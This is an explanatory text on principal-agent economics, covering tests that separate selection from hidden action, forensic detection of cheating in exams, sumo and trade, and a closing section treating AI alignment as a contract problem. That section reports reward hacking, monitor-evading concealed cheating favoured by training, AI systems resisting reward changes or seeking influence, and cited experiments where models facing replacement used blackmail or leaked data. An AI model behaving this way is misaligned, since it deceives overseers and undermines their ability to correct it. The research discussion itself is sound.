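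Finkelstein and McGarry, in *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information*, found this kind of offsetting in American long-term care insurance. They had people's own estimates of how likely they were to enter a nursing home, which most insurers lack. According to NBER's *Long-Term Care Insurance and Nursing Home Use*, they compared these estimates with an industry model's predictions, based on age, sex, physical limitations and mental functioning. People who thought their risk was higher than the model predicted were more likely both to buy insurance and to enter a nursing home. Yet buyers as a whole were not higher risk, because more cautious people also bought more insurance and entered nursing homes less, as Finkelstein and McGarry found in *Private Information and its Effect on Market Equilibrium*.

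Caution can hide careless behavior in the same way. If being insured raises a person's accident risk by two percentage points, but buyers started out two points safer, buyers and non-buyers will have the same accident rate. *Econometrics of Insurance* (2024) lists evidence that people differ in both risk and risk aversion in car, health and long-term care insurance, so a null result from the correlation test is weak evidence in any of these markets.

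### What drivers do after an accident

In 2003, Jaap Abbring, Pierre-André Chiappori and Jean Pinquet proposed a different test, which uses the order of events. It relies on French *experience rating*, in which a driver's premium depends on his past claims. By law, each driver has a coefficient that multiplies his basic premium. An accident that is his fault raises the coefficient by 25%, and a year without one lowers it by 5%.

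Because the system multiplies the premium after an accident instead of adding a fixed amount, each accident makes the next one more expensive. Suppose the basic premium is €400 and a driver starts with a coefficient of 1. Next year he will pay €380 if he avoids an accident and €500 if he causes one, a difference of €120. If he causes one, his coefficient rises to 1.25, and the two possible premiums for the year after that are €475 and €625. He now has €150 at stake, so he should drive more carefully if his care responds to incentives.

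Lasting differences in risk have the opposite effect, because they make accidents cluster among the same people. Suppose half of all drivers have an accident in 5% of years and the other half in 15%. Three-quarters of the drivers who have an accident this year will be from the riskier half, so 12.5% of those who have an accident this year will have another next year, compared with 9.7% of everyone else.

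Suppose an accident also makes each driver careful enough to cut his risk by a fifth for a year. The 12.5% then falls to 10%, slightly above 9.7%. Someone who compared the two groups would see almost no difference and might conclude that accidents don't affect how people drive.

The order of the accidents within each record solves this problem. Among drivers who had an accident in exactly two of three years, those whose risk never changes are equally likely to have had them in any pair of years. If an accident makes a driver more careful for a year, accidents in years 1 and 3 become 25% more likely than accidents in years 1 and 2. Both results hold however risky the driver is.

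Abbring, Chiappori and Pinquet looked at the timing of claims within a single contract year and found little evidence that French drivers became more careful after a claim. Inexperienced drivers showed a weak, statistically insignificant sign of it. This could also have come from learning, since a beginner who causes an accident may realize he is a worse driver than he thought and slow down, even if his premium stays the same.

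Dionne, Michaud and Dahchour tried to separate learning from incentives in *Separating Moral Hazard from Adverse Selection and Learning in Automobile Insurance* (working paper 2010, journal publication 2013). They used a French survey from 1995 to 1997 that followed people even when they changed insurers. The survey also covered accidents that drivers had not reported to their insurers, about a third of the total, which matter because drivers can learn about their own risk from them.

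Each of the three tests allows for lasting differences in risk between drivers. The p-value is the chance of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed if there were no real effect.

| Question | A yes suggests | Under 15 years' experience | Over 15 years' experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do drivers with a higher coefficient have fewer accidents? | Incentives or learning | Yes (p = 0.08) | No |
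| Do drivers who had full cover last year have more accidents this year? | Incentives | Yes (p = 0.03) | No |
| Do drivers who had an accident last year buy more cover this year? | Learning | Only with under 5 years' experience (p = 0.05) | No |

The second question is the most useful for identifying hidden action. A driver who learns that he is risky will tend to buy full cover and also drive more carefully, so if learning were the only effect, drivers who had full cover last year would have fewer accidents.

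Dionne and colleagues also tried the tests on simulated drivers whose motives they had chosen. The tests correctly detected whether hidden action and learning were present. But when the researchers stopped allowing for lasting differences in risk, the first test missed the hidden action, much as the simple comparison did in the example above.

The survey included few experienced drivers whose incentives had changed much, so its results don't show that experienced drivers ignore incentives. Most people with more than 20 years' experience already had the lowest possible coefficient, 0.5, and the first accident a driver causes at that level doesn't raise his premium. The results for newer drivers are suggestive, but they rely on people's own reports, a small sample and a specific statistical model. Abbring, Chiappori and Pinquet's method makes fewer assumptions, but it may miss real effects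 when accidents are rare.

### Assigning the terms at random

Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by assigning people's contracts themselves. In the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which enrolled American families between 1974 and 1977, a lottery assigned each family to one of 14 insurance plans. Families with generous plans were no sicker on average than the others, so any difference in their use of medical services came from the plan. People used fewer services when they had to pay for them, and most of the drop in outpatient care occurred between free care and plans that charged 25% of the bill. Chiappori and Salanié call the experiment a "Rolls-Royce" of the field and note that it cost $130 million.

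A lottery of this kind measures only hidden action, because nobody chooses a plan. To measure selection as well, the researcher has to let people choose a plan and then change its terms.

Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, did this with a South African lender that made small loans, typically about $150 for four months, at annual rates of around 200%. The lender wrote to 57,533 former clients and randomized three things:

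1. **The advertised rate.** Each letter offered a monthly interest rate between 3.25% and the client's normal rate, which was at most 11.75%.
2. **The actual rate.** After a client had applied and the lender had approved the loan, 41% of borrowers learned that they would pay less than the letter had said.
3. **The reward for repayment.** Once the paperwork was complete, 47% learned that they could keep their low rate on any further loans for a year if they repaid on time.

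In all, 5,028 people applied and 4,348 received loans. The three lotteries allow three comparisons.

| What differs between borrowers | What is the same | What a difference in default shows |
|---|---|---|
| The rate that attracted them | The rate they pay and the reward | Selection |
| The rate they pay | The rate that attracted them and the reward | Behavior |
| The reward for repayment | Both rates | Behavior |

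The design works only if the second and third steps are surprises, because clients who knew about the lower rates in advance could take them into account when deciding whether to apply. Karlan and Zinman found that neither applications nor approvals were related to the surprise rates, and no approved client turned down the loan.

The reward had the clearest effect. Borrowers who received it had default measures between 13% and 21% below the average. For example, about 12% of all borrowers fell far enough behind for the lender to start collection, and the reward reduced this by 2.5 percentage points. These borrowers had accepted the same kind of offer and owed the same interest as those without the reward, so the improvement must have come from what they did after taking the loan. They may have worked harder to earn the money or been more willing to hand it over, but the lender's records don't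 show which.

Lowering the actual rate had little measurable effect by itself. A higher advertised rate seemed to attract borrowers who defaulted more, but the estimates were never statistically significant.

Selection may also have mattered. On average, the actual rate was 3.5 percentage points a month below the lender's normal rate. Karlan and Zinman estimate that *advertising* a rate lower by that amount would also have reduced the share of borrowers in collection by about 2.5 percentage points, as much as the reward did, but this estimate is much less precise. The lender had also already removed many bad risks, because everyone in the experiment had repaid earlier loans well. First-time borrowers normally defaulted twice as often as repeat borrowers, but when the lender sent 8,000 letters to people it had never dealt with, only three replied.

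The experiment can separate selection from behavior because the incentives changed after the group of borrowers was fixed, so a surprise reward can affect default only through what the borrowers do. If two groups have the same final terms but default at different rates, the difference must come from who joined each group. The French accident tests use the same idea with less control, since an accident changes the driver's premium and may also change his opinion of his driving. Experimenters could make a similar change to an AI system's incentives after training.

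### Choosing a contract because of how one will respond

Even in this design, Karlan and Zinman's measure of selection includes both people with riskier prospects and people who expect to make less effort. A borrower who doesn't intend to try very hard to repay may not mind a high interest rate, because he expects that he often won't pay it. If high advertised rates attract borrowers like him, the lender will see more defaults even if their finances are no riskier than anyone else's. The two kinds of selection could also cancel out, so finding no effect of the advertised rate wouldn't rule out either one.

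The same thing can happen in health insurance. Suppose two employees, Anna and Ben, each use 1,000 of medical care a year when they pay for it themselves. With full cover, Anna would still use 1,000, but Ben would use 3,000. If full cover costs 1,500, Anna will decline it, and Ben will buy it if the extra care is worth more than 500 to him. Ben then costs the insurer 3,000. The extra 2,000 is due entirely to his behavior, since without cover he would have spent the same as Anna. But he bought the cover because he tends to respond this way, which is a lasting trait he had before he chose.

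This makes it harder to divide a correlation into selection and incentive effects. *Separating Selection and Incentive Effects in Health Insurance* studied people in Switzerland choosing among plans with different deductibles, and attributes 75% of the link between cover and spending to selection and 25% to incentives. If people like Ben choose the most generous plans, the size of the incentive effect depends on who chose which plan.

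Liran Einav and colleagues called this "selection on moral hazard" in 2013 and found evidence of it among the employees of a single American firm. They showed that ignoring it could lead an employer to overestimate what it would save by offering a plan with a high deductible. In the example, moving both employees from full cover to such a plan might save up to 1,000 each on average. But if the employer lets them choose, only Anna will switch, and she would not have used the extra care anyway.

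## Detecting deliberate deviation where incentives jump

Karlan and Zinman could tell behavior from selection because they changed the borrowers' incentives themselves. Researchers can't assign bribes at random, but ordinary rules often change an agent's incentives abruptly. One more mark on an exam usually matters little, but if the pass mark is 65, it matters a lot to a student with 64. Luck is about as likely to turn a 64 into a 65 as a 63 into a 64. If results change abruptly exactly where the reward does, someone has probably been deliberately influencing them.

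Duggan and Levitt (2002), in *Winning Isn't Everything*, trace this idea to 1846, when Adolphe Quetelet studied the heights of French conscripts. The army's minimum height was 1.57 meters. The heights followed a bell curve, except that too many men measured less than 1.57 meters and too few measured between 1.57 and 1.597. The figures don't show whether the men stooped to avoid service or the officials who measured them helped.

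Economists now call such work *forensic economics*. Zitzewitz (2012), in *Forensic Economics*, surveys studies of hidden behavior from unnecessary heart surgery to road builders who skimp on materials. A summary of the survey, Dartmouth's *Eric Zitzewitz* (2013), describes several methods. One is to compare two records that ought to agree. Ski resorts report more snow than government weather stations do, and the difference grows at weekends, especially at resorts within driving distance of a big city. Another is to rule out the stated reason for a choice. Personal finance magazines tend to recommend mutual funds that advertise with them, even after researchers allow for the funds' past returns and expenses. A researcher can also look for a sudden change in incentives, which usually takes four steps:

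1. Find a threshold or a date at which the reward for a slightly different result changes sharply.
2. Work out what the results would look like if nobody manipulated them.
3. Measure how far the actual results depart from that benchmark. A pile-up on the profitable side of a threshold is called *bunching*.
4. Look for other traces that manipulation would leave and innocent explanations would not.

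### Exam scores at the pass mark

New York high schools used to mark their own students' Regents exams, which students had to pass to graduate. The pass mark was 65. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Education, students were five times as likely to score 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues estimate in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* that teachers inflated about 40% of scores near the cutoffs.

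Hard work by students can't easily explain the bunching. A student who studies more may gain several marks, but only the person marking his paper knows that he is heading for exactly 64. The bunching also disappeared after New York reformed exam scoring, as Dee and colleagues report in the final version of their paper.

The motive is harder to establish. A teacher who rereads only the papers that just failed, and corrects only the mistakes that hurt the student, will produce bunching even if every correction is valid. Teachers were more likely to inflate the scores of borderline students who usually did well, so some may have thought they were correcting for a bad day. The extra marks raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of taking advanced courses by roughly 10.

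### Wrestlers one win short

In sumo wrestling, by contrast, honest effort could produce a jump in results at the point where incentives jump. In a tournament for Japan's top 66 wrestlers, each man fights 15 bouts. He is sure to rise in the rankings if he wins eight, and he falls if he wins seven. Duggan and Levitt found that a win was usually worth about three places, but the eighth was worth about 11. They estimated that each place was worth roughly $3,000 a year. For a wrestler with seven wins and seven losses, the last bout is therefore worth about $33,000 a year, while an opponent who already has eight wins risks only about $9,000. Both can gain if the opponent loses on purpose and gets something in return.

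"Winning Isn't Everything: Corruption in Sumo Wrestling" examines more than 32,000 bouts between 1989 and 2000. If every bout were a fair coin toss, 19.6% of wrestlers would finish with seven wins and the same share with eight. Instead, 12.2% finished with seven and 26.0% with eight. Wrestlers who needed one more win on the last day to reach eight got it about 75% of the time, when they would normally have won about half. If fixing alone caused the increase, about half of these bouts were fixed, because in every 100 bouts, 50 fixed wins plus 25 wins from the 50 honest bouts make 75.

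But a wrestler who needs to win his last bout knows it, and he may fight harder. Duggan and Levitt therefore looked at what happened the next time the same two men met. Wrestlers who had won when they needed to won this next meeting about 8 percentage points less often than expected, and their results were back to normal by the meeting after that. Wrestlers who had needed a win and lost showed no such dip. Extra effort doesn't explain why a man does worse against one particular opponent, once, and only if he had won, but a returned favor does.

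Other traces also favored fixing:

- The extra wins disappeared when the opponent was competing for a prize and so had his own reason to win.
- They disappeared in the three tournaments held while the press was reporting allegations of fixing.
- Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 men as corrupt and 14 as clean. When two of the supposedly corrupt men met, the one who needed the win got it 26 percentage points more often than usual. Bouts involving a supposedly clean wrestler showed no significant change.

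The data gave some predictions less support. The number of recent meetings between two wrestlers made no clear difference, although wrestlers who met often should have found it easier to trade favors. Three tournaments are also a small sample. Still, it is hard to think of an explanation other than match fixing that fits all of the traces. In 2011, Japanese police found text messages about fixed bouts on wrestlers' phones, and the sumo association cancelled a tournament.

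### Teachers who changed the answers

Sometimes the honest benchmark has to come from the same data as the cheating. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers and administrators who had cheated on multiple-choice tests in Chicago's elementary schools between 1993 and 2000. They ranked each classroom on two measures:

- **Score fluctuations.** Changing a pupil's answers raises his score this year but teaches him nothing, so a large gain should be followed by a small gain or a fall.
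- **Suspicious answers.** If a teacher alters many answer sheets, pupils may share an unlikely block of identical answers, or get hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

Suspicious answers and unusual score fluctuations can each happen by chance or for innocent reasons, but in ordinary classrooms the two are almost unrelated. Of 1,000 classrooms, 50 would be in the top 5% for suspicious answers. If the two were completely unrelated, only two or three of those 50 would also be in the top 5% for fluctuations. If 13 were in both groups, about ten of them would need another explanation.

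Jacob and Levitt expected few cheats among classrooms with moderately unusual answers, so they estimated the slight link between the two measures there and used it to predict results in the most suspicious classrooms. They attributed the excess over this prediction to cheating. Across nine combinations of cutoffs, their estimates ranged from 3.4% to 5.6% of classrooms a year.

The estimate depends on the assumption that the link would have stayed equally weak among the most suspicious classrooms if nobody had cheated. Jacob and Levitt tested their method more directly in spring 2002, when the Chicago schools retested more than 100 classrooms under supervision a few weeks after the normal tests. Jacob and Levitt had chosen most of these classrooms in advance as likely to have either a cheating teacher or a good one. The table shows pupils' average gains since the previous spring, in reading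 unless stated otherwise. The average classroom in the city gained 14.3 points on the original test.

| How the classroom was chosen | Gain on the original test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Likely cheating | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Likely cheating to hide poor teaching | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains, normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| At random (reading and math) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

More than half of the suspected cheats' gains disappeared within weeks, while the good teachers' gains lasted. This is strong evidence because Jacob and Levitt had committed to a prediction before the retest.

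Cheating also responded to incentives. In 1996, Chicago began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached national norms in reading, and soon afterward, in some grades, it began holding back pupils who failed the tests. Suspected cheating then rose in low-scoring classrooms, which had the most to lose, but not in high-scoring ones.

### Imports that disappear on the way to China

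Similar goods often carry different tax rates, so a tax schedule contains many jumps in the incentive to evade. Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, compared Hong Kong's reported exports to China with China's reported imports from Hong Kong, product by product. The two figures can differ for innocent reasons, such as clerical errors or goods in transit at the end of the year, but those differences should not grow with a product's tax rate. The gap, which they used to measure evasion, was 3% larger for each extra percentage point of tax.

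They also found some evidence that importers evaded taxes by declaring goods as similar, lower-taxed ones. Suppose China taxes one kind of frozen poultry at 20% and another at 10%. If importers declare the first as the second, Chinese records should show too little of the first and too much of the second. As this predicts, a product's missing imports were lower when closely related products carried higher taxes. An earlier version by Fisman and Wei also reports that evasion responded more strongly to tax rates where taxes were already high.

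This design has no single threshold, so it depends more on the assumption that innocent discrepancies are unrelated to tax rates. If highly taxed goods were also harder to count, innocent errors in the totals would look like evasion. But that would not so easily explain why the taxes on neighboring products mattered.

### The basketball teams that were only trying to win

Bookmakers often take bets on whether the favorite in a basketball game will win by more than a stated margin, the *point spread*. If the spread is 14, a bribed player on the favorite can engage in *point shaving*, playing badly enough that his team wins by only 8. Gamblers who bet on the other team then collect. Their reward jumps at the spread.

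In 2006, Justin Wolfers reported signs that point shaving was widespread in American college basketball. His data covered 44,120 games between 1989 and 2005, according to StatsMadeEasy's *Economists shave hairs on whether basketball games are fixed* (2006). If the spread is a fair forecast and luck is as likely to help as to hurt, a team favored by 14 should win by 1 to 13 points as often as it wins by 15 to 27. Strong favorites won by less than the spread more often than this benchmark predicts, and Wolfers estimated that players were shaving points in about 5% of games with large spreads.

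Bernhardt and Heston (2010), in *Point Shaving in College Basketball*, looked for the same pattern where point shaving was implausible. They found it in games with no betting line, where gamblers had little reason to bribe a player because there was no spread for him to stay under. They also used changes in the spread before a game, since large bets by gamblers who have bribed a player can move it. They concluded that teams' efforts to maximize their chance of winning explain the data better than corruption does.

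For example, a favorite that leads by 6 with a few minutes left can use up the clock, which makes both a defeat and a 20-point win less likely. The table gives invented results for 100 games with a spread of 14, leaving out wins by exactly 14. In the second row, players shave points in two games. In the third, careful play turns four defeats into narrow wins.

| | Favorite loses | Wins by 1–13 | Wins by 15–27 | Wins by 28 or more |
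|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric benchmark | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Some players shave points | 20 | 32 | 28 | 20 |
| Favorites protect small leads | 16 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

Both rows show four more narrow wins than wide ones, so Wolfers's comparison can't distinguish point shaving from careful play. But the favorite beats the spread 48 times with point shaving and 50 times with careful play. *Failing to Cover* cites research showing that heavy favorites beat the spread about as often as expected. That counts against widespread point shaving, unless bookmakers had already lowered their spreads to allow for it.

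Gregory (2017) built a better benchmark by using play-by-play data from the first halves of games to estimate how teams look for chances to score, then simulating teams that cared only about winning. The simulated teams' winning margins showed the same pattern that others had taken as evidence of corruption.

Most of the later research went against Wolfers, according to *A case study in sports law analytics*. But *Failing to Cover* finds that winning margins cluster on either side of the honest benchmark, which could mean that some favorites win by too little and some underdogs lose by too much. The evidence against Wolfers shows only that his pattern doesn't measure how common point shaving is. Point shaving certainly happens, and University of Maryland (2025) mentions a 1978 scandal at Boston College and a recent FBI investigation.

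He had found a real jump in incentives and a real departure from his benchmark, but he wrongly assumed that honest teams would produce symmetric margins, although the rules of basketball give them reasons not to. Duggan and Levitt also started from a simple benchmark, but they could check it against bouts in which nobody had much reason to cheat, and the extra wins disappeared in those bouts.

### From a group to a person

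Good evidence that a group contains cheats can still be weak evidence against any one member. Suppose that 100 Regents students would honestly have scored 64 and another 100 would have scored 65. If teachers add a mark to 67 of the 64s, 33 students end up with 64 and 167 with 65, which matches the five-to-one ratio in English. Nobody could look at those totals and think that they were luck. Yet 100 of the 167 students with a 65, or 60%, earned it. (The share would be lower if teachers also raised scores of 62 and 63.)

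A longer record helps only if the agent reaches the threshold often. Suppose a corrupt wrestler wins 75% of the last-day bouts that he needs to win, and an honest one wins 50%. If we start with even odds that a wrestler is corrupt, and he is, the method used earlier for failure rates would need about 53 such bouts on average to raise those odds to 1,000 to 1. A wrestler of average ability has seven wins after 14 bouts in only about one tournament in five. With six tournaments a year, he would take about 42 years to fight 53 such bouts.

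Jacob and Levitt's simulations show the same problem in classrooms. When they simulated crude cheating that gave half the pupils in a class six extra correct answers, their method flagged the class a little more than 50% of the time. When they simulated a good teacher who achieved the same gain, it flagged the class only 2% of the time. If 50 of 1,000 teachers with such gains were cheats, the method would flag about 25 of them and 19 of the 950 honest teachers, so more than four in ten of those flagged would be innocent. A statistical flag is therefore a much safer basis for an audit than for punishment. Chicago did not rely on the statistics alone, and used the results of the retests to begin disciplinary action.

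### Finding a pattern by searching for one

A researcher who tests 20 thresholds where nobody is cheating has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" jump at the 5% level. Choosing the benchmark after seeing the data also makes false positives more likely, because the results will usually look odd against some reasonable-looking benchmark.

Journals may make this worse by favoring shocking findings. In *What is Forensic Finance?*, Griffin and Kruger (2024) warn that this preference, combined with open-ended methods, can bias what gets published. They urge researchers to report when they look for wrongdoing and find none. They identify 426 papers on possible financial misconduct among 6,334 published in three leading finance journals since 2000.

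The studies above differ in how well they guard against this. The sumo ranking system set the threshold at eight wins before anyone looked at the data, and the Chicago retests checked the method against new data. Wolfers's study also used a threshold fixed in advance, and it shows that this precaution is not enough if the benchmark is wrong.

### Agents who hide the jump

Forensic methods work best on people who don't expect to be checked. A teacher who knows that researchers count scores of 65, the pass mark, can raise some borderline papers to 66 or 67 instead. The bump at the pass mark will then be lower and wider, and easier to mistake for chance. But she has to add more unearned marks to those papers, so anyone who rereads them is more likely to notice.

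In Jacob and Levitt's simulations, a teacher who scattered changed answers across the test was harder to catch than one who changed a block of consecutive answers. When six answers were changed for half the class, scattering them lowered the detection rate from more than 50% to 34%. When three were changed for a quarter of the class, the rate was only 4% for block changes and 2% for scattered ones. Very extreme cheating was almost always detectable. Their estimate of 3.4% to 5.6% therefore mostly counts teachers who cheated a lot. If that figure fell after the detection method became known, it could mean either that fewer teachers were cheating or that they had become more careful.

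A principal can also change the rule that creates the jump. Duggan and Levitt suggest removing the special reward for the eighth win, which would take away most of the gain from fixing the last bout. But researchers would then have no obvious place to look for any fixing that continued.

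## Contract theory as a model of AI alignment

A principal who changes a reward rule, as Duggan and Levitt suggested for sumo, has to work out what the new rule will encourage. Designers of AI systems have to do the same for the rewards they use in training. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries out actions, a *reward function* scores them, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. *AI alignment* is the problem of getting the resulting system to do what people actually want. Several researchers have treated it as a principal–agent problem, with the designer or user as the principal and the AI system as the agent.

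### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

A contract is *complete* if it specifies the agent's reward for every action in every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) points out that people can almost never write such contracts, and argues that reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons.

| Why contracts have gaps | Why reward functions have gaps |
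|---|---|
| The parties can't think of every situation | The designer can't either, so the system has unforeseen side effects |
| Drafting more terms costs too much | More engineering costs too much |
| A court couldn't verify some of the facts | No known training method can teach some of the goals |
| The parties plan to renegotiate later | The designer plans to revise the reward later |
| One side hides information for its own advantage | A capable system might hide information to protect its current reward |

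An earlier, longer version, also called *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), gives an example of each kind of gap. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, though it looks complete. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

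If perfect rewards are out of reach, the designer has to choose a good imperfect one, and some results from economics apply. A cashier rewarded for scanning faster may become less friendly. Similarly, speed is easy to reward in a self-driving car but letting other drivers merge is not, so a weaker reward for speed may produce better driving overall. A designer could also imitate the landlord who charges a fixed rent and lets the tenant keep the harvest. A system that labels photos for a social network might earn rewards for the network's growth and lose them for bad publicity, as well as earning them for correct labels. Growth and publicity are imperfect measures too, so these rewards would cover more situations but still not everything the designer wants.

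Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield are more tentative about systems that could resist a change to their rewards. A designer might have to compensate such a system for the change, as an employer buys out an old contract, and the original reward would then determine how much compensation it needs. They also suggest that a system's willingness to ask for human input could be a sign of alignment, because an aligned system loses less when a person overrules it. A misaligned system could pass a simple version of this test by asking only about decisions where it expects the person to agree.

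### What fills the gaps in human contracts

Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across an empty room. If someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot will knock the vase over, because its reward function has no penalty for doing so. A human mover whose contract pays by the box and doesn't mention vases will walk around it, because he expects to lose money, his job or his reputation if he breaks it, or because he would feel ashamed. Courts and customs have in effect added a term to his contract that requires him to avoid such damage.

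Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose building systems that can predict how a community would judge an action and treat its disapproval as a penalty. They oppose programming in a fixed list of norms, which they think is as impossible as writing a complete contract. Breaking the vase may be acceptable if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, but not if the patients believe the vase is sacred.

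Disapproval has become much easier to predict since 2019, because language models can usually predict that people would object to a broken vase. Designers still have to train the robot to give that prediction more weight than the reward for one more box, and the reward they use for this training will have gaps of its own. With human contracts, a court can also consider a case that nobody foresaw and make the mover pay afterward. If a robot breaks the vase, a court can fine the company that deployed it, which gives the company an incentive but doesn't change the robot's reward function.

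### Do smarter agents cause larger losses?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has described a future in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as company profits or few complaints about crime, while people slowly lose control of society's direction. Some systems would also seek influence for its own sake.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that research on agency doesn't support this fear. He finds it plausible that losses from delegation grow roughly in line with the value of the work. An agent who gets twice as much done may also waste or keep twice as much, but the principal still comes out ahead. Economists' models usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, and so in a sense infinitely smart, yet the losses in those models are typically modest. Hanson compares humanity to a twelve-year-old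 monarch, who would not obviously do worse by choosing more capable advisers. He thinks anyone who expects AI to be radically different has to argue for it.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson answered that the models leave out what people worry about. After an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. In nearly all the models, the agent is perfectly rational, but the principal also knows every action he could take.

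In the 169/64 example, working and shirking each give the agent 10 units of satisfaction, and the model assumes that he then works. Suppose a cleverer agent discovers that he can forge a success for 1 unit of effort. The forgery will do the principal great damage later, but it gives the agent 13 − 1 = 12 units, so he forges, whereas a less able agent who never thought of forging would have worked.

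We choose the amount of damage in this example ourselves. Carlier and Davidson therefore doubt that adding unforeseen actions to the models would teach us much, since the conclusions would follow almost directly from the assumptions. Hanson disagrees, because this is also true of the supply and demand model, which is still useful. He adds that ordinary employers also fail to foresee some actions, so economists would have had good reason to model this if it caused a large share of real agency problems.

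Hanson is right that the literature doesn't predict catastrophe. But most of its models couldn't predict one, because they assume the principal has already thought of every action the agent could take. The lack of such a prediction is therefore weak evidence that delegating to smarter agents is safe.

Much of the literature also measures *agency rents*, which are narrower than the harm Christiano describes. An agency rent is what an agent gets beyond the minimum needed to make him take the job. Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario doesn't need unusually large rents, because AI systems could slowly accumulate ordinary ones and use them to gain influence. Models of agency don't cover what an agent does with his earnings, so his rent is the same whether he saves his wages or uses them to attack the principal.

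### Does imperfect monitoring create rents?

Carlier and Davidson first wrote that conflicting interests and imperfect monitoring *will* give agents some rent, meaning more than they could get elsewhere. A commenter questioned this because in a standard model the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer that leaves the agent no rent, and competition among agents for the job should also remove any rent. Carlier and Davidson changed "will" to "could", but they still thought rents likely because real competition is never perfect.

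The 169/64 contract supports the commenter's view. The extra 4 that the principal pays on average only compensates the agent for risk, so the agent earns no rent.

Rents appear when something limits how low pay can go. In the example from Dütting and colleagues, pay can't fall below zero, and the agent keeps 0.5 after his costs. Competition wouldn't remove this rent. If a rival offered to do the job for a smaller reward, he would have no reason to choose the harder action once hired, so the principal would turn him down. An agent can also earn a rent from private knowledge, for instance if only he knows how easy the job is for him. Imperfect monitoring therefore doesn't produce rents by itself, but it can contribute to them even when competition is strong.

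Most AI systems don't receive wages. Carlier and Davidson suggest that the equivalent might be spare computing power that a system can use for its own purposes. A system that can't carry anything over from one task to the next would have difficulty accumulating rents, even if its users monitored it poorly.

### Where training differs from a contract

An employer must take her employees' tastes as given, but LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that AI systems are different because they have no inherent values and people program their objectives. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield agree that designer and system share a goal in principle, but note that a conflict of interest can arise as soon as the system starts training on an imperfect reward.

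LaCroix's description fits a hand-written objective better than it fits a language model. A language model's designer chooses the data and the rewards, and so has far more influence over its preferences than an employer has over a worker's, but can't directly set what the model ends up pursuing. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) cites experiments in which models facing replacement resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information.

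Two other parts of the standard contract problem, the participation constraint and the agent's risk aversion, have no obvious counterpart in training. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats the reward designer as the principal and a language model as the agent. The model maximizes its average reward minus a penalty for departing from its original behavior, which roughly corresponds to the cost of effort. There is no participation constraint, since the model can't turn the job down. The model also isn't risk-averse about its reward, because only the average counts. The principal therefore has no equivalent of the extra 4 she pays in the 169/64 example, and she loses one of the main reasons for keeping incentives weak. Noisy rewards can still make training slower and less reliable.

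A fine deters a human agent because he expects it before he acts, and it need not change his tastes. A penalty in training, by contrast, comes after the act and changes the system so that the act becomes less likely.

Missed detections are more harmful in AI training than in contract theory. Frick and colleagues could recommend lenient tests because nobody shirks under a contract that works. During training, a system sometimes misbehaves, and misbehavior that earns a good score becomes more likely. False alarms matter less if they are rare enough, because penalizing every failure still favors diligence if careless work fails more often than diligent work.

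Training can favor concealment. Suppose a monitor flags half of all open cheating, a tenth of honest work and a twentieth of concealed cheating. If the system is rewarded only for avoiding flags, concealed cheating scores best. The same monitor would give a human employee the same incentive, but the employer could remove it by changing the rules. An AI designer who drops a bad reward still has the model it produced and has to retrain it.

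The remaining question is whether the principal can forecast how the agent will respond. In the model used by Wang and colleagues, she can do so exactly. The new probability of each answer is proportional to

(original probability) × e^(reward/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original behavior. Suppose a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and β is 1. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the designer uses these values as the rewards, the model gives the neutral answer only 23% of the time, and the user gets 1.23 on average. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise the share of neutral answers to 69% and the user's average to 1.69. The best reward function therefore need not match what the user wants.

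Wang and colleagues prove that, if rewards must lie between 0 and some maximum, the best rule gives the maximum to every answer above a threshold and nothing to every answer below it. They tested a smoothed version on two small language models, and it earned a higher average reward than the alternatives in every setting. GPT-4 rated its answers at least as good as those of the unshaped methods about two-thirds of the time, which is only modest support because that figure includes ties.

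The formula assumes that the model responds optimally to its rewards. Very large rewards can also produce incoherent answers that still score well, which is why Wang and colleagues set a maximum. Forecasting is even harder when two systems learn in response to each other, and the designer may have to find good rewards by trial and error.

### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, tried this with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small language model for programming. The *solver* receives a problem and either writes code or declines to answer. The *auditor* sees the problem and the code, and either stays silent or writes a test that the code should fail if it has a bug. The researchers then run the code against the correct tests and give each outcome a value.

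| Solver | Auditor | Value to the principal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code | No flag | 1.0 |
| Wrong code | Flags it | 0.5 |
| Declines | – | 0.1 |
| Correct code | Flags it | −0.3 |
| Wrong code | No flag | −1.0 |

These values are separate from the rewards that the two models receive in training. The principal chooses those rewards to steer the models toward outcomes she values.

The theory behind the experiment is again the inspection game, with a solver that gains from submitting plausible wrong answers. But models that learn in small steps don't generally settle at the game's equilibrium. The principal would most like correct answers and no audits, which isn't an equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues argue that she can keep the models near that outcome by changing the rewards as they learn.

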